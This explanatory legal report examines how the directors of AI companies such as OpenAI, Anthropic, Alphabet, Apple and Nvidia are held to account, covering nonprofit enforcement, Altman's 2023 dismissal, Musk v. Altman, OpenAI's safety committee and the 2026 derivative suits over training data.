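- A release now has a 2% chance of leading to a major attack, which would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $600 billion.

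The expected cost of an attack is $2 billion for the company (2% of $100 billion) and $12 billion for everyone else (2% of $600 billion). On average, a delay therefore leaves shareholders $6 billion worse off but society as a whole $6 billion better off. These figures leave out what users would gain from having the model sooner.

| | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the directors delay only to protect the public? | No | Yes | Yes |
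| May they release now because the profit justifies the risk? | Yes | Yes, after considering all three interests | No |
| Must they delay? | No | No | Probably, unless they think an early release serves the mission better |
| Who could challenge a release? | Any shareholder, with little chance of winning | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Investors and perhaps an attorney general |

Alphabet's directors can still delay if they honestly doubt the estimates. At an 8% chance of an attack, the company's own expected loss would equal the cost of waiting. The directors might also think that $100 billion understates what a disaster would do to the company's reputation. But they may not delay for the hospitals' sake alone if they accept that shareholders will lose $6 billion. In practice, directors can usually explain a delay by their doubts about the estimates, and a judge would defer to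 that explanation.

Anthropic's directors do not need that explanation. They can say openly in their minutes that the delay will cost shareholders money and that protecting hospitals is worth it. They can also release the model instead, provided they have studied the danger and nobody could call the decision irrational. Whichever they chose, a shareholder who objected would need about 24,100 shares (at the offer price) to sue, and would probably lose. The Trust could urge the directors to wait, and replace the three it elects if they refused, but by then the model might already be public.

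OpenAI Group's directors would have to leave the $8 billion out of the calculation, at least as money for shareholders. They would weigh $12 billion of expected harm to outsiders against whatever humanity would gain from having the model six months earlier. A director could vote for release by arguing that the model would help hospitals find weaknesses in their software before criminals did. The director would need evidence for that argument, and the Safety and Security Committee could reject it and order the delay itself. A director who justified release by saying that investors were counting on the revenue would be breaking the charter.

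If a statute forbade the release until the safeguards worked, all three boards would have to wait, whatever the delay cost.

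## Who can hold a nonprofit board to account?

Usually only a state attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for breaching their duties to it. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could vote the directors out or bring a derivative suit, and courts rarely let donors or beneficiaries sue. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, therefore answer mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates.

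### Care and loyalty without shareholders

Delaware holds nonprofit directors to much the same duties of care and loyalty as business directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court applied corporate law instead of the stricter law of trusts. The court added that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets.

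Directors cannot change a nonprofit's purpose just because they prefer another. In 1999 a New York judge refused to let the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital close, sell its building and open small clinics. Its directors had decided to sell before properly considering whether to stop running a hospital.

The best-known case on how careful nonprofit directors must be is *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), about Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington, D.C. Two officers ran the hospital's finances almost alone for years. The board had created a finance committee and an investment committee, but neither met until 1971, more than a decade later. Much of the hospital's money sat in accounts that paid little or no interest, some of them at banks with ties to the trustees. Patients sued, arguing that the waste had raised their bills.

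Judge Gerhard Gesell found no conspiracy to enrich the banks. He held the trustees to the standard for business directors, so they could leave investment decisions to others and would not be liable for honest mistakes. But they had to supervise the people they relied on, which the committees that never met had failed to do. A trustee with ties to a bank also had to disclose them, mention any reason a deal with that bank might be bad for the hospital, and stay out of the vote. Gesell found that trustees had breached their duties, but he awarded no damages and removed no one. He ordered the board to adopt a written investment policy and review it regularly, and he required new trustees to read his opinion.

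Delaware's courts do not have to follow Judge Gesell's opinion, though lawyers often use it as a guide. Under his standard, the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may leave model testing to OpenAI's staff, but they would breach their duty if they stopped meeting or never questioned the results.

Gesell's concern with money applies to OpenAI too. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A law that nearly every state has adopted requires charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances make it wiser not to. The directors have some good reasons to keep the shares, which are hard to sell while OpenAI is private. But the Foundation's power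 to appoint the company's directors comes from a separate class of shares, so it could sell many of the others without losing that power. The Foundation's directors are probably safe from liability if they have discussed the risk of holding so much in one company, but less so if they never have.

### Why attorneys general are the main enforcers

A charity's money is meant for the public, so the law makes a public official responsible for protecting it. Delaware News notes that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". If any beneficiary could sue, a charity might spend its money fighting lawsuits from people who merely disagreed with it.

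| Who | Can they usually sue a nonprofit's directors? | At the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Yes | Delaware and California both have authority |
| Members | Often, if the nonprofit has members who vote | No outside members elect the directors |
| A fellow director | It depends on the state | Uncertain, because Delaware has refused this right to directors of business corporations |
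| A donor | Rarely, unless the gift reserved a right to sue or created a trust | Elon Musk tried |
| A beneficiary | Only with a special interest, such as that of Sibley's patients | Almost nobody would qualify |

Donors usually cannot sue because the law treats a completed gift as the charity's own property. For example, the Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport money for scholarships in medical fields, and students used some of it to study nursing. When the university closed its nursing school, the foundation sued to get the money used as intended. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the foundation had no right to sue because the terms of the gift had not reserved one. Donors can avoid this problem by including a right to sue in the gift agreement.

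An attorney general can demand documents, block a sale, ask a court to remove directors and recover money for the charity. In 2024 New York's attorney general persuaded a jury that Wayne LaPierre, the longtime leader of the National Rifle Association, had cost it $5.4 million by misusing its funds. But that case was about disloyalty. Delaware lets nonprofits adopt exculpation clauses, so an attorney general who proves only carelessness may get a court order but no damages.

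The weakness of this system is that nobody can force an attorney general to act. Most states assign few lawyers to charities, and attorneys general are politicians with other priorities. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI in 2025. Since then, the California and Delaware offices have been unusually active on OpenAI. California's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack names the Foundation as a defendant, and Delaware has issued a subpoena. A smaller AI nonprofit might never hear from either office.

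### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the board's six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Altman from the board, along with its chair, Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president. In its announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

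The directors had a good deal of evidence. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. But the evidence had gaps. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that some of what he believed at the time was second-hand.

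The board warned almost nobody. Murati heard the night before that she would become interim chief executive. Altman found out on a video call at about noon on the Friday, shortly before the announcement, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had only minutes' notice. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

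#### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly and without a full inquiry. They had not warned important people outside the board or given Altman a chance to respond, and they had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

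The directors who oversaw this review joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them some reason to prefer a conclusion that didn't blame anyone too much. But the finding that the old board acted lawfully did not help Altman, so it is probably reliable.

In May 2026, Murati testified by video at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Altman had sown distrust among executives and misled some of them, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. She also said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the crisis, and that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. Her testimony supports the directors' reasons for distrusting him, but it also supports their critics, because she supplied much of the directors' evidence and did not want him removed.

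#### Would the decision have passed the business judgment rule?

The protection would probably have covered the four directors, since none of them stood to make money from Altman's departure in any obvious way. Altman had reportedly tried to push Toner off the board over an academic paper, which might have given her a personal motive, but one director's grudge would not usually remove the protection from the other three.

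It is harder to say whether the directors were grossly uninformed. Trans Union's directors sold a company without finding out what it was worth, whereas OpenAI's had to decide whether they still trusted their chief executive, Sam Altman, and they knew more about that than anyone else could. Delaware law has no general rule entitling a chief executive to a hearing. A critic could argue more persuasively that the board failed to find out what would happen after it removed him. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Microsoft supplied its computing power. Both facts were material and easy to learn. The directors could answer that asking around would have revealed the plan to Altman, and that they honestly thought the company would stay calm. Their failure to inquire looks like a serious mistake, but a court would probably not call it gross negligence.

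The legality of the meeting itself was less certain. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), directors secretly planned to dismiss a chief executive and did so at a regular board meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court let the dismissal stand and confirmed that directors need no advance notice of what a regular meeting will discuss. But a special meeting generally requires notice to every director, and a board can act without a meeting only if all its members consent. By Brockman's account, the rest of the board was on the call with Altman, but Brockman was not invited. Depending on the bylaws, Brockman or Altman might have persuaded the Court of Chancery that the vote was invalid. They did not need to try, because both were back at work within a week.

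#### Why it failed anyway

The four directors had the legal power to choose OpenAI's chief executive but could not make anyone work for the person they chose. Their one-line explanation convinced neither the staff nor Microsoft, and Murati, their choice as interim chief, soon sided with the employees. The directors might have done better with a short investigation by an outside lawyer, a successor committed to staying, and a fuller statement of reasons, though none of these was legally required for the dismissal.

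Reinstating Altman was also legally defensible, because a nonprofit's directors may decide that it cannot pursue its mission without its researchers. When executives warned that OpenAI could collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this might be consistent with the mission. Directors of an ordinary company could hardly say that about their own business, but a nonprofit's purpose can outlast the organisation, and OpenAI's mission is for AI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it.

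### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. Donors usually cannot enforce a completed gift, so when he sued in August 2024, he argued that his donations had created a charitable trust. If someone gives money for a sufficiently definite charitable purpose, a court may treat the recipient as a trustee who must use the money for that purpose, and the donor may then be able to sue.

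Musk's lawyers relied partly on messages from 2015. When Altman asked him to donate $30 million over five years, Musk replied that he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman wrote to him about plans for a nonprofit to develop AI safely and distribute it widely. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman broke the trust by moving the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into a for-profit company, in which Brockman obtained a stake worth $30 billion. They also accused Microsoft of helping. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) recounts.

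OpenAI answered that Musk had never attached specific conditions to his gifts, and that it had spent the money years earlier. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that there was no evidence of any restriction, and that Musk had himself discussed creating a for-profit subsidiary before he left (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Altman's 2023 dismissal came up repeatedly, and Musk's side used it to suggest that even OpenAI's board had not believed him.

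The outcome depended on when Musk's claim arose. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so the claim had to have arisen after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its cap on profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to throw the case out as too late, because the timing depended on disputed facts.

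On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, because a judge decides claims of this kind, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case. Several questions therefore remain undecided:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust at all;
- whether Altman and Brockman breached it or unjustly enriched themselves;
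- whether Microsoft knowingly helped them; and
- whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should have barred his claims.

The trial also did not settle whether OpenAI had handled AI safely, because the judge excluded most evidence on that subject. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt replied that the decision was substantive, because Musk had saved his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt is right that time limits serve a purpose, but the verdict does not show that OpenAI kept its promises.

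Musk had wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. In the latest reported step, he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a factual question. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the judge had applied the wrong legal rule about when the three years began.

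Even if he loses, the attorneys general keep their own powers. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, and its agreement with OpenAI "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

### The 2025 agreements

The attorneys general obtained promises that Musk could not. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a conventional company that could sell shares, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed the change for years. In October 2025, both offices agreed not to object, in return for 20 commitments. The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) covers the main ones, including a rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

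#### Control of the company's board

The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote on directors. Before the Foundation agrees to give up control or change the mission, it must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice and pay for any experts the office hires to study the plan.

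The Foundation can remove directors. Under the company's charter, shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27% and everyone else 47%. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take Microsoft and about 84% of the remaining shares, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. These rules make it hard for investors to take over the board, but they could still remove a director who seemed too cautious.

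#### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI (2024)). Altman left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and the board gave it the power to delay releases.

The 2025 agreements protect that power. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security. Kolter must receive any safety information that goes to the company's board. But neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's powers is public, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need its approval.

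The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested two delays. He added that nobody at the company had resisted. His testimony shows that the power is more than a formality, but the committee's use of it is hard to assess further because the public does not know which models were delayed, for how long or why.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less encouraging testimony. He said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain, the coalition of OpenAI's critics, objected in its September 2026 report that this leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the board's role. But the committee seems to have no staff of its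 own, and part-time directors who depend on the company for information will find it hard to challenge what it tells them.

#### Two boards with mostly the same people

OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance its mission and commercial success together. Directors who sit on both boards know the business better than outsiders would. But if the Foundation considered replacing the company's board, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be voting on their own seats.

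On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the states' deadline, Paul Christiano became the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. He is a non-voting observer at the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year, concedes that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

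Christiano is more independent than most directors. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, says he owns no OpenAI shares, and does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) puts that risk at 15% over three years and asks the public to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify. However, he has only one of eleven votes, and he is likely to criticise the company less freely in public as a board member.

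Other directors have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six among the ten serving before Christiano arrived. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Gesell's rule in the Sibley case suggests that Altman and D'Angelo could keep their shares and their seats, but would have to disclose the interest and leave the decision to others. It is not publicly known whether they did so.

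OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, with outside lawyers, provides the annual training that the states required for directors who sit on both boards. The training is supposed to help directors resist pressure from the company, so it would be more reassuring if the Foundation chose who taught it.

The Foundation has its own financial reason to favour faster releases. It holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares, that pays off only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The money would go to charity, so even a director with no stake in the company might see a faster release as a way to do more good.

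### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

Not For Private Gain went through the 20 commitments one by one in September 2026:

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation appoints the company's directors; the committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' training; regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protecting teenagers; board committees made up of independent directors |
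| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; giving the nonprofit enough staff |
| Not yet due | 2 | The second Foundation-only director; the annual report |

The coalition did not conclude that OpenAI had definitely broken any of them, but it could not confirm most of them because the evidence is private. The attorneys general can ask for that evidence. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. What they discuss is confidential, so the public has to trust that the officials are asking good questions.

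Apart from the Hugging Face attack, the coalition's strongest criticism concerns the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promised to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level, which would require new safeguards. It then rated its Astra model "critical" for hacking without having updated the framework. OpenAI did not ignore the danger, since it paused much of Astra's training and said it would revise the framework. But a safety committee should have asked for the new rules before Astra reached that level.

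OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which was meant to make such questions easier to answer. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, and no report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI could argue that the agreement sets no exact date and that the company has until the end of the year. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer, and whether the Foundation will keep control after OpenAI sells shares to the public.

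A report on the mission may still be hard to judge. In Fortune (2026), the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argues that because neither organisation's mission statement mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". He is right that almost any decision can be described as benefiting humanity. The 2025 agreements partly address this problem, because they name safety and security explicitly and make a committee responsible for overseeing them. If OpenAI publishes no report, California can take the dispute to court, where it would be far easier to prove that the report is missing than to prove that OpenAI neglected its mission.

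## What can investors sue an AI company's directors for?

Investors can sue an AI company's directors for harming the company or for misleading people who traded its shares. Suits over harm to the company are hard to win, and none of the 2026 suits over AI training seems to have produced a ruling by early December. People who buy shares in a public offering have a stronger claim. Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act of 1933, directors can owe damages for a false statement in the offering documents even if they believed it, unless they prove that they investigated properly.

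| Claim | What investors must prove about the directors' state of mind | Who receives the damages |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit for breach of duty | Usually bad faith, because most charters exculpate carelessness | The company |
| Section 11, over a share offering | Nothing, though directors can defend themselves by proving that they investigated | People who bought the offered shares |
| Rule 10b-5, over any misleading statement to investors | Intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness | People who traded at the wrong price |

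### From a records demand to a settlement

A well-prepared shareholder demands the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute before filing a derivative suit. The shareholder must have a proper purpose. Investigating wrongdoing qualifies if there is some credible evidence of it, and a detailed news report may be enough.

Until 2025 the Court of Chancery could order a company to hand over emails if its formal records were inadequate. Under the 2025 amendments, a shareholder who wants more than minutes and other formal records must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the extra records are necessary. If a company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

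Suppose a safety researcher emails the chief executive that a model has failed a test, and the chief executive does not tell the board. A shareholder could probably not obtain the email, but could obtain board minutes that don't mention the test. That omission might support a claim that the directors failed to set up a system for reporting safety problems to the board, but the shareholder might never learn that the model had failed the test.

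The company can also insist that the records it provides be treated as part of any later complaint, so the judge can read the full minutes and not just the shareholder's extracts. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, point out that this helps directors only if the minutes are good. They think an entry noting only that the board received an update on AI gives no protection. A useful entry might record that directors asked about a backlog in checking a model, requested written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up.

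Most shareholders argue that it would be futile to ask the board to act before they sue. In Delaware, a shareholder who does ask concedes that the board can consider the request impartially, and the business judgment rule usually protects the board if it refuses.

The current test for futility comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), which grew out of the share plan that Facebook abandoned in 2017. Facebook had spent more than $20 million defending the plan in court and paid $68.7 million to the lawyers who challenged it. A pension fund sued the directors to recover this money. The Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask three questions about each director:

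1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

The suit can proceed if the answer to at least one question is yes for at least half the directors, which means five on a board of nine. The pension fund lost because it had mainly accused the directors of carelessness. Facebook's charter protected them from damages for that, so they did not face a substantial likelihood of liability. A shareholder who only accuses an AI company's board of approving a release carelessly will usually lose at the same point, before a judge considers whether the board was careless.

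If a suit survives, the board can hand it to a special litigation committee, often made up of directors who joined after the events. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the committee investigates and may ask the court to end the suit. The committee has to prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably, and even then the judge may refuse. In 2003 the Court of Chancery refused a request from a committee of two Stanford professors on Oracle's board, because some of the people they investigated had close ties to Stanford. AI safety is a small field in which companies, charities and universities often fund or employ the same people, so an AI developer could have similar trouble finding independent investigators.

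Most suits that get past these stages settle, and a judge must approve the terms. Insurers funded the settlements at Boeing and Meta, but other settlements consist mainly of the company's promises to govern itself better. In Alphabet's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), pension funds for Detroit's police and firefighters and for Bucks County employees settled a suit with the company and its directors over alleged violations of competition law. Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance. Because the suit was meant to help Alphabet and the money is Alphabet's own, shareholders gain only if the spending prevents larger losses later.

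### The 2026 suits over training data

At least seven derivative suits accuse directors of letting their companies train AI on copyrighted work without permission, or of helping another company do so. *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted the August suit against Apple's board as the fifth, after suits at Nvidia, Microsoft and Adobe. A second Microsoft suit and one against Alphabet's board followed.

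The theory varies slightly between companies. A shareholder of Adobe sued 14 current and former directors and officers in April, after authors filed copyright suits against the company and its share price fell by more than 25%, according to The D&O Diary (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers* (2026) describes a more indirect claim, that Microsoft's directors breached their duties by investing in OpenAI and supplying the computing power it used to train on unlicensed works.

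#### Apple

Phil Rosen, a shareholder, sued eight Apple directors and six other current or former officers in federal court in California on August 14. Bottini & Bottini's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations:

- Apple trained its OpenELM language models partly on Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books.
- It trained a video model on about 70.8 million clips that others had taken from YouTube by getting around technical protections.
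- It extracted voiceprints from recordings without the written consent that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires.

The evidence that Apple used Books3 looks stronger than the evidence that its board knew. Apple named RedPajama, a larger dataset that included Books3, in a published paper and model descriptions. In October 2023, Hugging Face reported in its documentation that Books3 was no longer available because of alleged copyright infringement, and Apple released OpenELM in April 2024. But a research team could have chosen the data without consulting a director.

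Two shareholder proposals are the best evidence that the subject reached the board. In 2024 a fund linked to the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked for a report on Apple's use of AI and objected to training on copyrighted work without consent or payment. A 2025 proposal raised similar concerns. The board recommended voting against both, so the directors had presumably read them. But they would not have learned from either proposal that Apple had used pirated books. In response to the 2025 proposal, the board stated that Apple conducted a legal review of each component of its training data. If Apple did so, the directors can argue that they relied on the company's lawyers. If not, the statement supports Rosen's separate claim that Apple's proxy statements, the documents used to ask shareholders for their votes, were misleading. He brings that claim under section 14(a) of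 the Securities Exchange Act, which let him sue in federal court. He alleges only negligence, but he would have to connect the false statement to a vote that harmed shareholders.

Apple is incorporated in California, so its directors' duties fall under California law, which protects directors less than Delaware law does. A California company's charter cannot shield directors from liability for recklessly disregarding a serious risk to the company, or for a pattern of inattention that amounts to abandoning the job, and it cannot shield officers at all.

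Rosen also argues that Apple's spending of about $45 billion on its own shares was waste, because its false statements had inflated the price. Even if he is right about the statements, Apple lost only the amount it overpaid. If the truth would have lowered the price by 2%, for example, the loss would be about $900 million.

#### Alphabet

Rosen brought a similar suit on Alphabet's behalf on November 11 against 13 directors and officers, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) summarises the complaint. Rosen alleges that Google trained its models on pirated books from Z-Library and on LAION-400M and LAION-5B, two huge collections of web images. He also alleges that Google took music from YouTube and that it extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of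 hours of speech without consent.

Delaware law governs these directors' duties, even in a California court. Fair use is a possible defense to the copyright claim but not to the voiceprint claim. The directors probably knew of the Illinois law behind the voiceprint claim, because Google had paid $100 million to settle an earlier suit under it. But that suit was about face recognition in Google Photos, so Rosen would still have to show that training a voice model creates a "voiceprint" and that the directors knew Google was doing this without consent.

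The underlying copyright case is unfinished. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed the claims against Alphabet and those involving ten of Google's AI models, but let some infringement claims against Google continue, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports. Until such cases end, the companies' losses are mostly legal fees, and judges often pause a derivative suit to see whether there will be larger losses to recover.

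### Did the boards choose to break the law?

Rosen accuses both boards of adopting an "unlawful business strategy". He is trying to use the rule in *Massey* that directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. If he can prove they did, he does not need to show that they ignored a warning.

The directors will mainly argue that nobody knew whether the training was illegal. Fair use, a defence in American copyright law, allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco differed on how it applies to AI. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not proved harm to their market, although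 he thought that training without permission would often be illegal.

If a lawyer told directors in 2024 that fair use probably covered their company's AI training, they did not knowingly break the law, even if a court later disagrees. Delaware has no clear rule for a board that hears the chance of winning is only 40%. It is sensible to distinguish directors who honestly judge their position to be legally sound from directors who choose to break the law because they think the training is probably illegal but expect authors not to sue. Rosen alleges that both boards followed an "ask forgiveness not approval" model. If those words appeared in a board paper, they would suggest that the directors had chosen to break the law.

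The fair use defence is weaker for pirated copies, especially after Alsup's ruling. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which their lawyers called the largest publicly reported copyright recovery, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). A board that left pirated books in its training data after that could not easily claim it was unaware of the risk. People who bought Anthropic's shares in the November offering probably could not bring a derivative suit over that payment, because they did not own shares when the company downloaded the books.

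Rosen's other evidence of knowledge is the "tidal wave" of lawsuits against AI developers, which he calls red flags. A suit against the directors' own company is a better warning than one against a competitor, which shows that a practice may be risky but not that their company does it. Even a suit against their own company is only an accusation, though. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that authors may pursue claims that Nvidia trained on their books, but the court did not decide whether Nvidia had infringed their copyrights.

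Apple's code of conduct, which forbids employees to use copyrighted material without legal permission, doesn't help Rosen much either. He cites it to show that the directors knew the rules, but it also suggests that any employee who used pirated books was breaking company policy rather than carrying out the board's strategy.

The Apple complaint lists public filings, press releases and news reports among its sources, but no board minutes. It also seems hastily written. It counts eleven directors but names eight, and a web address it gives for Apple's proxy statement contains "adbe", Adobe's stock symbol. Like the Alphabet complaint, it attributes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement to a suit by music publishers, though the settlement was with authors. Such errors do not defeat a claim, but they suggest that the lawyers adapted a standard document, when the law requires specific facts about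 individual directors. On the public evidence, both suits are likely to be dismissed unless Rosen can show that directors discussed the disputed data.

If Apple replaces several directors before Rosen amends his complaint, he would also have to show why the new ones could not judge the claims impartially. In *Apple, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a case about Apple's alleged agreements not to recruit other companies' staff, a California appeals court held in 2017 that shareholders who amend a dismissed complaint must generally show that asking the board in office at the time of the amendment to sue would be futile.

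### Nvidia and Megaspeed

On November 18, shareholder Steve Schnipper sued officers and directors of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, on the company's behalf. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026) reports his allegation that Nvidia's filings between October 2025 and November 2026 misled investors about its links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. The defendants include Jensen Huang, the former chief executive, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive.

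Schnipper says the US government has been investigating Megaspeed since late 2024, mainly over whether Nvidia's advanced chips reached China through it. In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman told the New York Times that the company had visited Megaspeed's data centres several times and "found no evidence of diversion". But Schnipper says a Commerce Department official who visited one of them in 2024 found it suspicious. Megaspeed disputes the press reports about it.

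A spokesman's remark to a newspaper is not a company filing, and an official's suspicion matters only if Nvidia's directors heard about it. Selling restricted chips to China without a licence is illegal, so if board minutes showed that the directors heard about the suspicion and did not ask for an investigation, the case would look more like an ordinary red-flag claim.

The suit also shows how a derivative claim can follow a class action. Other investors are suing Nvidia for securities fraud in a class action. If the company has to pay them, Schnipper wants the responsible directors and officers to reimburse it for part of the cost. If Nvidia wins the class action, most of that claim disappears.

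### What section 11 requires

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that buyers receive. Section 11 applies if the statement contained an untrue material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to stop it from misleading buyers. They can sue:

- the company;
- everyone who signed the statement, including the chief executive and chief financial officer;
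- every director, whether or not they signed;
- the underwriters, which are the banks that sell the shares; and
- accountants and other named experts, but only for the parts they prepared or certified.

Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually do not have to prove that they read the prospectus. Congress passed the law after the 1929 crash to make the people best able to check a prospectus responsible for checking it. The company itself has almost no defence if a material statement was false.

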